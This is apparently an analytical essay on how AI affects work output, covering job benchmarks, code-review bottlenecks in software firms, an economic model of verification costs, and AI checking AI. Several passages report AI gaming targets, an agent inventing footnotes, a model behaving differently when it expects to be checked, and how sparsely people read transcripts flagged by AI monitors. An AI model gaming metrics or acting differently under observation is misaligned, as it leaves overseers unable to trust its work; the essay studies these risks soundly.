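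Task length looks like a smaller cause of the gap than the averages suggest. GDPval's win rates fall as tasks get longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, and it concluded that time horizons fit this kind of work poorly. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a third benchmark, whose tasks in banking, consulting and law take only about two hours. Its best score in February was 30 percent, far below GDPval's.

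File types probably matter most, since GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index mostly requires things like 3D models, video and graphic design. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 percent of the time on GDPval but completed only 2.5 percent of the projects on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, although it had a lower reasoning setting there. The early successes on the index included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval tasks, but also sound effects and logos. The agents' tools also hurt their results, because they worked on Linux desktops, where Photoshop doesn't run, and had to use free substitutes.

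Both benchmarks supply everything the AI needs, so missing context can't explain much of the difference between them. It better explains why high scores on either may not carry over to an ordinary job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 had to work out for itself where to find the data and how to approach the task, and it did worse.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a newer benchmark, goes much further in this direction. It tested models in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12 percent. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the finance test is a mock private equity deal in which the model must search about 2,000 files, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are also very hard in other ways, so the low scores don't isolate the effect of context.

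### Epoch AI's objection to job benchmarks

GDPval looked like the best candidate for a benchmark that could give early warning of job automation, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Models matched professionals on it soon after its release, but the economic effects stayed small. Epoch AI's explanation is that real work is messier than the clean, self-contained tasks benchmark makers need in order to grade models quickly and often.

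Epoch AI is right that we can infer little about whole jobs from a GDPval score, but muted economic effects are weak evidence for this. Its article appeared about two months after GPT-5.2, and an early warning should come before the effects. The formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used also implies that a model at parity with experts would less than double an expert's speed, and only on the self-contained digital tasks that GDPval covers. Modest effects are roughly what we should expect from that, even if every firm adopted the models at once.

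Epoch AI recommends that people in many occupations pick three tasks they do regularly and spend a little time getting AI to do them. It also recommends that they record where the AI fails, forecast when it will succeed, and test it again as models improve. The standard for success is whether they would use the result.

Its writer tried this with three tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface for a complicated economic model, and the site worked but its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the writer still preferred to start from scratch, so checking and correcting the article took more work than it saved. The last task was copying a finished article to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of them but invented the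 footnotes, and its cursor once hovered over the button that would have published the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

The writer put the chance that AI could do each task by the end of 2026 at 5 to 10 percent, rising to 50 percent between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task. Even after that, the writer expected to keep the job for some years by moving to work that AI still did badly. This is one person's opinion of a few hours' work, so it can't replace a benchmark with 1,320 tasks, but it does include the time spent explaining, correcting and giving up, which a win rate leaves out.

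Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the institute, and none met its standard for employees. One of the six, Fable 5.2, led the Remote Labor Index that same month, so a model can complete four in ten freelance projects to a client's satisfaction and still fall short of that standard.

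Kan and colleagues object to GDPval for a different reason. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay off quickly. If they are right, an average across many sectors could look unimpressive even while AI transformed chip design. But chip design is a small part of the economy, and overall growth would still depend on the sectors they left out, such as government and real estate.

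Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores predict how much firms use AI. Newsroom America reported in December that OpenAI's economists had linked benchmark gains to faster growth in use. Weekly requests to the most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November. But a firm can send more requests without producing more, particularly if its staff repeat requests for the same piece of work.

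Data from Upwork come closer to actual paid work. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. AI doesn't seem to be simply replacing freelancers, although clients may now be giving the smallest jobs to AI instead of posting them.

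## Software firms, where code is written faster than it is reviewed

Software developers use AI more heavily than most workers, and they record nearly every step of their work. They save changes to a program in small batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, the developer submits it as a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before merging it into the shared code. Now and then the team packages the merged code as a release for users. Researchers can therefore count how much code goes into review and how much software is released, rather than estimate these amounts from benchmarks.

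### Amdahl's law and an engineer's week

Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out what they can gain from extra processors, gives the exact amount. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. AI makes a share p of it go s times faster, so that part now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

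speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An engineer who works 40 hours a week might spend 16 of them coding, 8 reviewing code, and 16 on everything else, such as design and meetings. If AI makes coding five times faster, the coding takes 3.2 hours and the whole week's work takes 27.2, so output per hour is 1.47 times as high. If coding became instant, the work would still take 24 hours, and output per hour would be 1.67 times as high.

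AI code may also need more review. If review grows by half, from 8 hours to 12, the week's work takes 31.2 hours and the gain falls from 1.47 to 1.28. Review would have to grow to 2.6 times its old length to eliminate the gain. For a tenfold gain, people could spend at most four hours on the week's work, even if AI did the rest instantly.

Forty percent may be too high an estimate of coding's share of the work. Dubach (2026), in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that coding takes 25 to 35 percent of the development cycle. At those shares, even instant coding would speed up development by a factor of only 1.33 to 1.54. The formula is also optimistic in assuming that engineers can spend the hours they save on the slower tasks. If only a few senior people can review code, faster coding just lengthens the review queue.

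### What happened in 718 firms

Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using 300 million work events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. Economists call this design a staggered difference-in-differences.

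The comparison works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But by the end of the period, 95 percent of the firms had adopted agents, which leaves few firms for comparison and little time for slow effects to appear.

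AI assistants, which suggest code as a person works, raised lines of code by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents, which can complete long tasks semi-autonomously, raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. These are averages across each adopting firm, including engineers who barely used the tools, so the effect on heavy users is probably larger.

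Chen and Stratton measured output by counting the issues that teams resolved in task-tracking programs such as Jira. A team resolves an issue when the code for it goes into use. They also counted epics, which cover entire features or projects. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rises were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. Teams might have been resolving fewer but bigger issues, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

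This result alone doesn't show that review is the cause. If the extra code means engineers write code 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law predicts a gain of only 10 percent for the engineer in the example, even if review takes no longer than before. If review takes 50 percent longer, the predicted gain disappears. Chen and Stratton's estimates are compatible with both cases.

Review records are better evidence. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, and comments per request rose by 35 percent. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the share of requests sent back for changes almost doubled. Firms also moved more employees into reviewing code, increasing the share who do it by 14 percent.

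The rise from 7 days to 10.5 is in elapsed time, much of which a request may spend waiting, so it doesn't mean that reviewers did 50 percent more work. Comments are a slightly better guide to their effort. With 23 percent more requests and 35 percent more comments on each, the total number of comments rose by about 66 percent. AI tools wrote some of them. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* puts their share at 23.3 percent, which would leave people writing at least 27 percent more comments than before. It is therefore a reasonable guess that the review burden rose by half, though the number of comments doesn't show how many hours reviewers spent.

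Jellyfish, which supplied the data, offered other explanations in a post about an earlier version of the paper. Engineers may spend the saved time testing or cleaning up old code, which doesn't show up as new features. Firms may also keep AI away from their most important products, or it may be too early to see results. Jellyfish has an interest in the question because it sells software that helps managers look for such bottlenecks, but these explanations are sensible and could all be true alongside the review bottleneck.

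Firms could instead have used the gain to do the same work with fewer people, as Furman would at the CEA. Chen and Stratton found no sign of this either. They rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9 percent after firms adopted agents. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8 percent.

### How one company doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, and set no limit on spending for AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

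AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer with colleagues in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give much smaller average effects of around 14 to 18 percent, and one of these estimates is not statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with time.

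The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Still, the data don't show how much the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company coped mostly by having people check less. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while an AI tool reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. People commented on only 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent, and many of the reviews they still did were approvals without comment.

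These figures imply that the number of reviews with comments grew to about 1.7 times its old level. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each did only slightly more careful reviewing than before. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout. Careful human review therefore grew with the number of reviewers and hardly at all with AI. Nearly all the rest of the added code was approved without comment or had no human review.

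Some of that code was no longer fully checked, unless the developers who submitted it read it closely first, which the data don't record. The company was moving gradually toward autonomous AI. So far there is no obvious sign of harm, since the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, but that measure includes only faults that somebody notices and decides to reverse. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that Google's 2025 DORA survey linked AI adoption across the industry to faster delivery but less stable software, though a survey can't show that AI caused the instability.

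The gains were also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories (the folders that hold a project's code) created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that is not statistically significant. This may help explain why AI slowed experienced developers down by 19 percent on mature open-source projects in METR's experiment of early 2025. The tools have also improved since then. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment but found the new data unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. It now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025.

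### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found much larger effects on coding and followed the work through to release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

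Autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180 percent with agents that work on their own until a task is done. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their old level. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. Pass-through, the share of a productivity gain in one task that reaches final output, was therefore about a sixth (a 30 percent gain in releases from a 180 percent gain in commits).

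Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How well a larger amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. If code (C) and human effort (H) have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

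output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Equal weights are a simplifying assumption, but output has a ceiling with any weights as long as human effort stays the same.

The three groups of researchers all counted pull requests, which makes their results easier to compare:

| Study | Who it covers | Change in pull requests | Change in finished software |
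|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | 718 firms that adopted agents at different times | +23% | No clear change, at most +12% |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one keen company | +46% in the main estimate, +109% before adjustment | Not measured |
| Demirer and colleagues | More than 100,000 developers on GitHub | About +150% | +30% releases |

Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers compared. Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms, while Demirer and colleagues looked at individuals who chose to use the tools. Someone may adopt an agent because they are about to start a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to account for this by matching people on recent activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but the possibility is hard to rule out completely. A study by He and colleagues looked at a company with unusually good conditions for AI,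 and they regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The finished products also differ, because a hobbyist can publish a release at any time, while a firm resolves an issue only when its code is in use. Demirer and colleagues had little information on software that firms build for themselves or for other firms. Some of the code may also ship weeks or months later (Quartz, 2026), so part of the gap between commits and releases could close with time.

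Human review may matter less on GitHub than in firms. *On Autopilot* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. If the developers in Demirer and colleagues' data behaved similarly, the missing releases must have had other causes as well, such as the work of testing a program, deciding it is ready and finding users.

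Data from app stores support this. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on three of the four marketplaces they examined, but use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The share of apps with almost no audience grew. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and removing human reviewers would not solve either problem.

### When tests do the checking

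A person doesn't have to read every line of code if a computer can test whether the program works. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He co-founded Bun and now works at Anthropic.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel, which translated 535,496 lines in about two days. Two further AI reviews checked each commit for faults before it went in. At first the new code wouldn't compile into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

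The port took 11 days and added more than a million lines. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of those days monitoring the work. He read outputs for problems and told Claude to change the process that had produced them. For confidence in the result, he relied on AI reviewers and on a set of tests with a million assertions, each of which checks one specific behavior of the program. The tests didn't depend on the language of the code, so they could check both the old version and the Rust one.

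Sumner reports that Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since June 17, and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms at least that it shipped. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company migrated ten other packages in a month, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines. Anthropic sells the model that did the work, so it is likely to publicize its successes, but a program in daily use is stronger evidence than a demonstration.

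Anthropic says that such migrations used to take years. If one engineer would have needed two years, or about 500 working days, then with 11 days of supervision the checking ratio is about 0.02, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5 on GDPval. This could count as either checked AI or autonomous AI labor. Sumner watched the agents almost constantly, more closely than most employees would accept. But a human team working for two years would surely have taken more than 11 days of a manager's time, so the agents got less supervision than the team would have for the same work.

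In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave AI agents two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders along the way, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was of low quality, and the agents tended to stop too early or work on the wrong things.

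The researcher estimates that in March 2026 AI could complete tasks of this kind half the time, even when they would take a person a month to several years. That is around 20 times the time horizon on METR's tasks. The horizon was much shorter at 90 percent reliability. These are one researcher's judgements of projects the post doesn't identify, so nobody else can check them. Sumner's port does make them easier to believe.

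Tests that are easy to run help AI companies train models, because a computer can grade the work. They also let an agent find its mistakes and keep trying until it passes, so few of them are fatal even if it makes many. The researcher had the agents write tests themselves too, which works when it's clear what the program should do. On an AI research task where progress depended more on choosing good ideas, the agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress.

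The Bun port was especially suitable for this because the old program defined the correct behavior and the tests already existed. A team building a new product has to decide what the product should do before anyone can write tests for it, and an agent can pass every test and still build something customers dislike.

### Can firms increase the share that AI speeds up?

Amdahl's law holds p, the share of work that AI speeds up, fixed, but firms can change it. Suppose AI makes both coding and review five times faster. Then p rises from 40 to 60 percent, and the engineer's speedup rises from 1.47 to 1.92. If both became instant, the speedup would be 2.5. Once coding is five times faster, it takes only 12 percent of the remaining hours, so speeding it up further would save very little, and firms have a strong reason to try speeding up review.

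By March 2026, 80 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data used AI for some code review, but people still wrote more than three quarters of the review comments. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI's code gets good enough to need less human review. Infobae notes that their data don't yet show this happening.

A firm can also decide which code needs a person's attention. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* suggests considering how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. A prototype to be discarded next week needs little review, while software that handles customers' money needs a lot. Banks and hospitals probably have more code that needs close review. A firm that follows this advice saves reviewers' time even if the AI doesn't improve, and it can monitor whether the lightly reviewed code causes trouble.

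*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a developer, explains why some human review may survive even very good AI review. If AI can review code well, firms will have it do so first, and people will see only code that has passed the best available automated check. But if a machine can't be accountable for a failure, some person must be, and that person has to understand what the machine wrote. The argument is strong where the law or a contract requires a responsible person. Elsewhere a firm may accept the risk, as it does when it installs outside software that none of its staff have read. At He and colleagues' company, about a third of pull requests already went without human review.

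Firms may also be missing opportunities outside coding. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies still use workflows they designed before AI. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups then found 44 percent more uses for it, mainly in product development and strategy. If a little information helps that much, many firms probably haven't found all the work that current AI could speed up. But a use that saves ten minutes a week barely changes p, so more uses don't necessarily mean much more output.

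For the engineer in the example, even instant coding and instant review leave 16 hours of other work each week. A tenfold gain would require cutting 12 of those hours too. Some are spent in meetings about who should write or review what, which might disappear along with the coding and review themselves. Others are spent finding out what customers want and deciding what to build, and nobody has a million tests for checking an agent's answers to those questions.

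## An economic model in which checking becomes the scarce input

Other industries may also run short of reviewers, as software firms already have. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. By AGI they roughly mean AI agents that act with broad discretion instead of following narrow instructions. Once such agents are common, they argue, growth will depend less on intelligence than on people's capacity to check what the agents have done. This supports the view that checking is the bottleneck, but their model also implies that firms may remove human oversight long before AI is reliable enough to work without it.

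### Two costs

The model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × knowledge)

Compute is the computing power available for AI. Knowledge includes published science and a firm's private data. Doubling compute halves the cost of automating every task, so with enough compute AI can do any task cheaply.

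The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show. A compiler reports some errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait ten years to learn whether an investment was good. Experience makes checking quicker, because experts can often predict the outcome. If a check costs $600, a reviewer with three times the experience can do it for $200 at the same wage. But if such reviewers are so scarce that they earn four times as much, the check costs $800. Catalini and colleagues call this problem "verification cost disease".

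### The measurability gap

In the model, a task is cheap to automate if AI costs less than a worker's wage. It is affordable to check if the check costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most the firm will pay to be sure of the result. These two thresholds divide all tasks into four regions:

| Region | Doing it with AI | Checking it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Cheap | Affordable | Making a picture for a slide |
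| Runaway risk zone | Cheap | Too expensive | Running a hedge fund whose steady returns hide the risk of a crash |
| Human artisan zone | Expensive | Affordable | Fixing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit zone | Expensive | Too expensive | Choosing which new startup to fund |

Tasks can move between regions. For example, AI can already write a persuasive memo about a startup. A fund that treats the memo as the whole job has moved the task into the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues warn that work with slow feedback is "dangerously easy to fake".

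The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks. AI can do 40 of them cheaply and people can affordably check 60, with 30 tasks in both groups. The gap is minus 20 percentage points, but ten tasks are in the runaway risk zone, meaning that they are cheap to do and too expensive to check. If more compute lets AI do 90 tasks cheaply, including 55 of the 60 that people can check, the gap rises to 30 points and the zone grows to 35 tasks. Catalini and colleagues accept that the gap can be negative while the zone still contains tasks, so the zone's size is a better measure of the danger than the gap.

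### Why firms use work that nobody has checked

In the model, firms often carry on past the point where checking becomes too expensive, because other people bear much of the cost of the firms' mistakes.

Suppose AI saves a firm $1,000 on a report, and a check that catches every mistake costs $1,200. One report in 20 contains a mistake that does $30,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1,500 per report, but the firm expects to pay only $300 of it. If the firm checks the report, it loses $200. Skipping the check gains the firm $700 on average and costs everyone else $1,200.

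Better tools might cut the cost of the check to $400. The firm would then gain $600 by checking but still $700 by not checking, so it would check only if it had to pay for more of the damage. Cheaper checking therefore doesn't guarantee that firms will check more.

This result depends little on the rest of the model, since economists have long known that firms take too many risks when other people bear the harm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a single worker and reaches a related conclusion, that small changes in the worker's ability or the AI's can switch the worker from doing a task alone to delegating it, with or without checking the result. If many workers are near such a switching point, a modest improvement in AI could lead many of them to stop checking at once.

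This complicates the argument that output will stay low until AI can work without people in the loop. Employers may remove people sooner because keeping them there costs too much, even though the AI still falls well short of autonomous labor. Measured output can then rise while its actual value doesn't, because a client pays as much for a faulty report as for a sound one until somebody finds the fault, and national accountants record the payment.

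### The hollow and augmented economies

Catalini and colleagues call an economy full of such work hollow. Its agents meet their targets but use real resources on things nobody wanted. A tutoring program, for instance, might earn high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. The model measures the waste as:

waste = (1 − alignment) × (1 − checked share) × agent labor

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely agents do what people intended. If agents supply 100 units of labor, alignment is 0.9, and 40 percent of the work is checked, six units are waste.

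An economy becomes hollow when an extra agent wastes more than it adds. Suppose a unit of checked work adds as much as a unit of waste destroys. Agents then do more good than harm if alignment is above 0.33 when people check 40 percent of the work, or above 0.89 when they check only 10 percent.

Two processes push the economy in this direction. First, reviewers gain experience by doing the work themselves, and AI takes over the junior jobs that used to give them this experience. In the model, if hands-on work falls by two thirds and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by two thirds too, and checks cost three times as much at the same wage. Second, when experts correct AI, they produce training data that makes their own field cheaper to automate. As evidence of the first process, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25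 in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that fewer people are getting the training, though it's too early to tell whether reviewers have become worse.

In the augmented economy, firms use the same agents, but checking keeps up with them. Firms pay for the damage they cause, tools summarize what agents have done, and juniors practice in simulations. Catalini called this economy "a verification infrastructure project" in an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*. He expects it to need brain-computer interfaces eventually, which suggests he doesn't think keeping up will be easy.

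### What the model assumes

The gap widens because the basic model assumes that more compute lowers the cost of doing every task but not the cost of checking. If compute lowered both costs, the gap could shrink. Catalini and colleagues consider letting AI check AI, but they add a large penalty for shared mistakes and assume its size instead of estimating it.

They also assume that checking costs more the longer a mistake could stay hidden, even if the review takes only an hour, because someone has to answer for the result all that time. This cost is closer to an insurance cost than to the verification cost defined earlier, and it makes nearly all long-term work look too expensive to check.

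Unchecked agent work adds nothing to output in the model, even if the work is good. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests had no human review, and it's hard to believe all that code was worthless. The model can partly avoid this problem because it counts automated tests as part of doing the work. But then "verification" means only the checking that machines can't do, so the claim that verification depends on people is partly true by definition.

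The hollow boom doesn't follow from the equations either. Catalini and colleagues write that measured GDP "explodes" in a hollow economy, but they use the same symbol for GDP and output, and output excludes unchecked work. In the equations, plentiful agent work can partly make up for scarce human judgment, so there is no strict cap on output of the kind the paper describes. If the two have equal weight and capital's share of output is a third, a tenfold rise in checked work roughly doubles output, and further rises increase it more. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software does imply a cap.

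In *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) found the paper fun but wondered whether it was "theory slop", with some of the economics included for show. Catalini and colleagues thank four chatbots for their work on the manuscript and say they provided the "intent and verification" themselves. This makes the paper an example of checked AI work, but it uses one symbol with two meanings, which suggests that the check was incomplete. They promise to formalize several parts fully in a later version, including the contrast between the two economies. They explain why firms skip checks more convincingly than what happens to the whole economy.

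### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University uses the same argument in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026) to predict that AI will raise productivity less than computers did. American output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could mostly trust the results, because a spreadsheet given the right inputs calculates correctly. AI produces plausible text and code that may be wrong, so users still need the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls the time they spend checking its output a "verification tax."

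Frey contrasts METR's early 2025 experiment, now rather dated, in which AI slowed programmers down, with a study in which an AI assistant raised customer support workers' productivity by about 14 percent. Novices gained the most, although they were presumably the least able to judge an answer. Frey attributes this to support questions being standardized and their answers being easy to evaluate. That is reasonable, but it means the tax that checking imposes can be low even for people without much expertise.

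His third example is an emergency court motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed with citations AI had made up. The opposing lawyers noticed. Anyone with a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists, so this is better evidence that firms skip quick checks than that checks take a lot of work.

Frey's comparison with computers depends on the average size of the tax, which he doesn't estimate. Even a tax as high as GDPval's checking ratio would allow a large gain if AI rarely failed and could do enough of the economy's work.

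The hollow economy and Frey's forecast would also affect productivity statistics differently. Measured productivity should grow slowly if firms check everything, but if they skip the checks, it should grow quickly at first and the damage should appear later. Frey cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that productivity grew by only 0.2 percent over 2025, after adjusting for how hard people and machines were working. This fits Frey's forecast better, though most firms didn't yet have much experience with agents. Catalini seems to expect a bit of both. His paper says AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, but he told Farsight that checking is "the last mile", which helps explain why the full effects haven't appeared yet. Both forecasts could be right if firms skip checks where mistakes cost them little and hold back where someone might sue.

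### Can AI check AI?

If people are too slow, other AI systems could do the checking. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10 percent of documents and an AI checker misses a tenth of those mistakes. Then 1 percent of documents go out with a mistake. If the checker misses half of the mistakes because it tends to make the same ones, 5 percent of documents go out with a mistake.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among models that are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the problem persisted in newer systems, where two kinds of AI judge erred in the same places even when the researchers used each vendor's better model.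 Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreements among the human graders, which the data can't separate from real mistakes.

Shared blind spots make AI review worse than independent review, but not worse than no review, which is the alternative for work that people would never have checked. In the example, 5 percent is still better than 10. AI review does harm if it persuades people to drop checks that would have worked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much misplaced trust can matter. When reviewers were told the error rate was 3 percent, instead of the true 30 percent, they didn't look up a single figure in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

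Other blind spots are easier to fix. In one case from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a faulty answer once it could see the three passages on which the answer was based. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which AI proposes possible errors in a piece of work and then tests each proposal repeatedly. The aim is to reject as much bad work as possible while limiting how much good work is thrown out. The method found errors in published papers that the original authors confirmed, and it helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a branch of mathematics. Experts still did the final check and confirmed those results, but they had fewer bad candidates to read. AI can therefore lower the checking ratio a good deal without replacing the last human reviewer.

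### Samples and liability instead of full review

A firm can estimate how often AI gets a task wrong by checking a sample. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that before skipping review, a firm should complete about 3/q audits without finding a mistake, where q is the highest error rate it would accept without review. If the true error rate were q, that many audits would all come back clean only about 5 percent of the time. If q is 1 percent, the firm needs about 300 clean audits, whether it then runs a thousand similar tasks or a million.

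Human checking doesn't have to grow in proportion to AI's output, because a good sample tells a firm something about the work it didn't check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use samples, but they see this as rationing that lowers the share of work that gets checked. Lawyers already use samples to judge unchecked work when AI sorts documents for a lawsuit. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reports that they check samples from different categories before deciding what to hand over.

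Auditing a sample of tasks is a poor way to guard against rare disasters. If a firm can accept only one mistake in 100,000 tasks, it needs 300,000 audits that find no mistakes. The tasks also have to be alike, and a new model may require a new set of audits. The agent must also behave the same way whether or not it expects to be checked, and Catalini and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus behaved differently.

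AI companies check very little by hand. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that each week Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work and people read about 50 of them. Those 50 are at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Reading only flagged transcripts can't show how many problems the monitors miss, but reading even a small random sample would give some idea.

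Liability changes who pays for mistakes but doesn't detect them. If the firm in the earlier example had to pay for all the damage, it would check its reports at $400 a check, but at $1,200 it would go back to having a person write them. Strict liability could therefore bring the bottleneck back wherever checking is expensive.

Catalini and colleagues expect a few large firms to sell AI work with a guarantee that covers losses when the work fails. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that companies able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit". This should work best for common tasks with quick results, because an insurer can learn the failure rate from past claims. Insurers would have no such record for a task whose failures take ten years to appear, and a payout can't repair every kind of damage.

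### Whether checking stays expensive

Evidence on how much time people spend checking is more limited than the confident theories might suggest. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time. Of these, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking AI output, while the rest kept at least three quarters of it. The survey probably understates the burden because it leaves out scientists for whom checking used up all the time saved.

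The same paper cites estimates that researchers who adopt AI produce 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts. If authors don't check this work, reviewers have to, which *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) compares to passing on a debt. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that reviewers will inevitably be unable to cope unless AI helps, for example by rerunning the code behind a paper. But its proof largely assumes this conclusion, because it holds human capacity fixed while the number of claims keeps rising.

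Most studies of human oversight are also old for this purpose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence on the subject predates agents that can work for long periods. Newer data from firms show longer waits for code review and more code that no person reviewed.

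## Takeoff models, and how they count work that people still check

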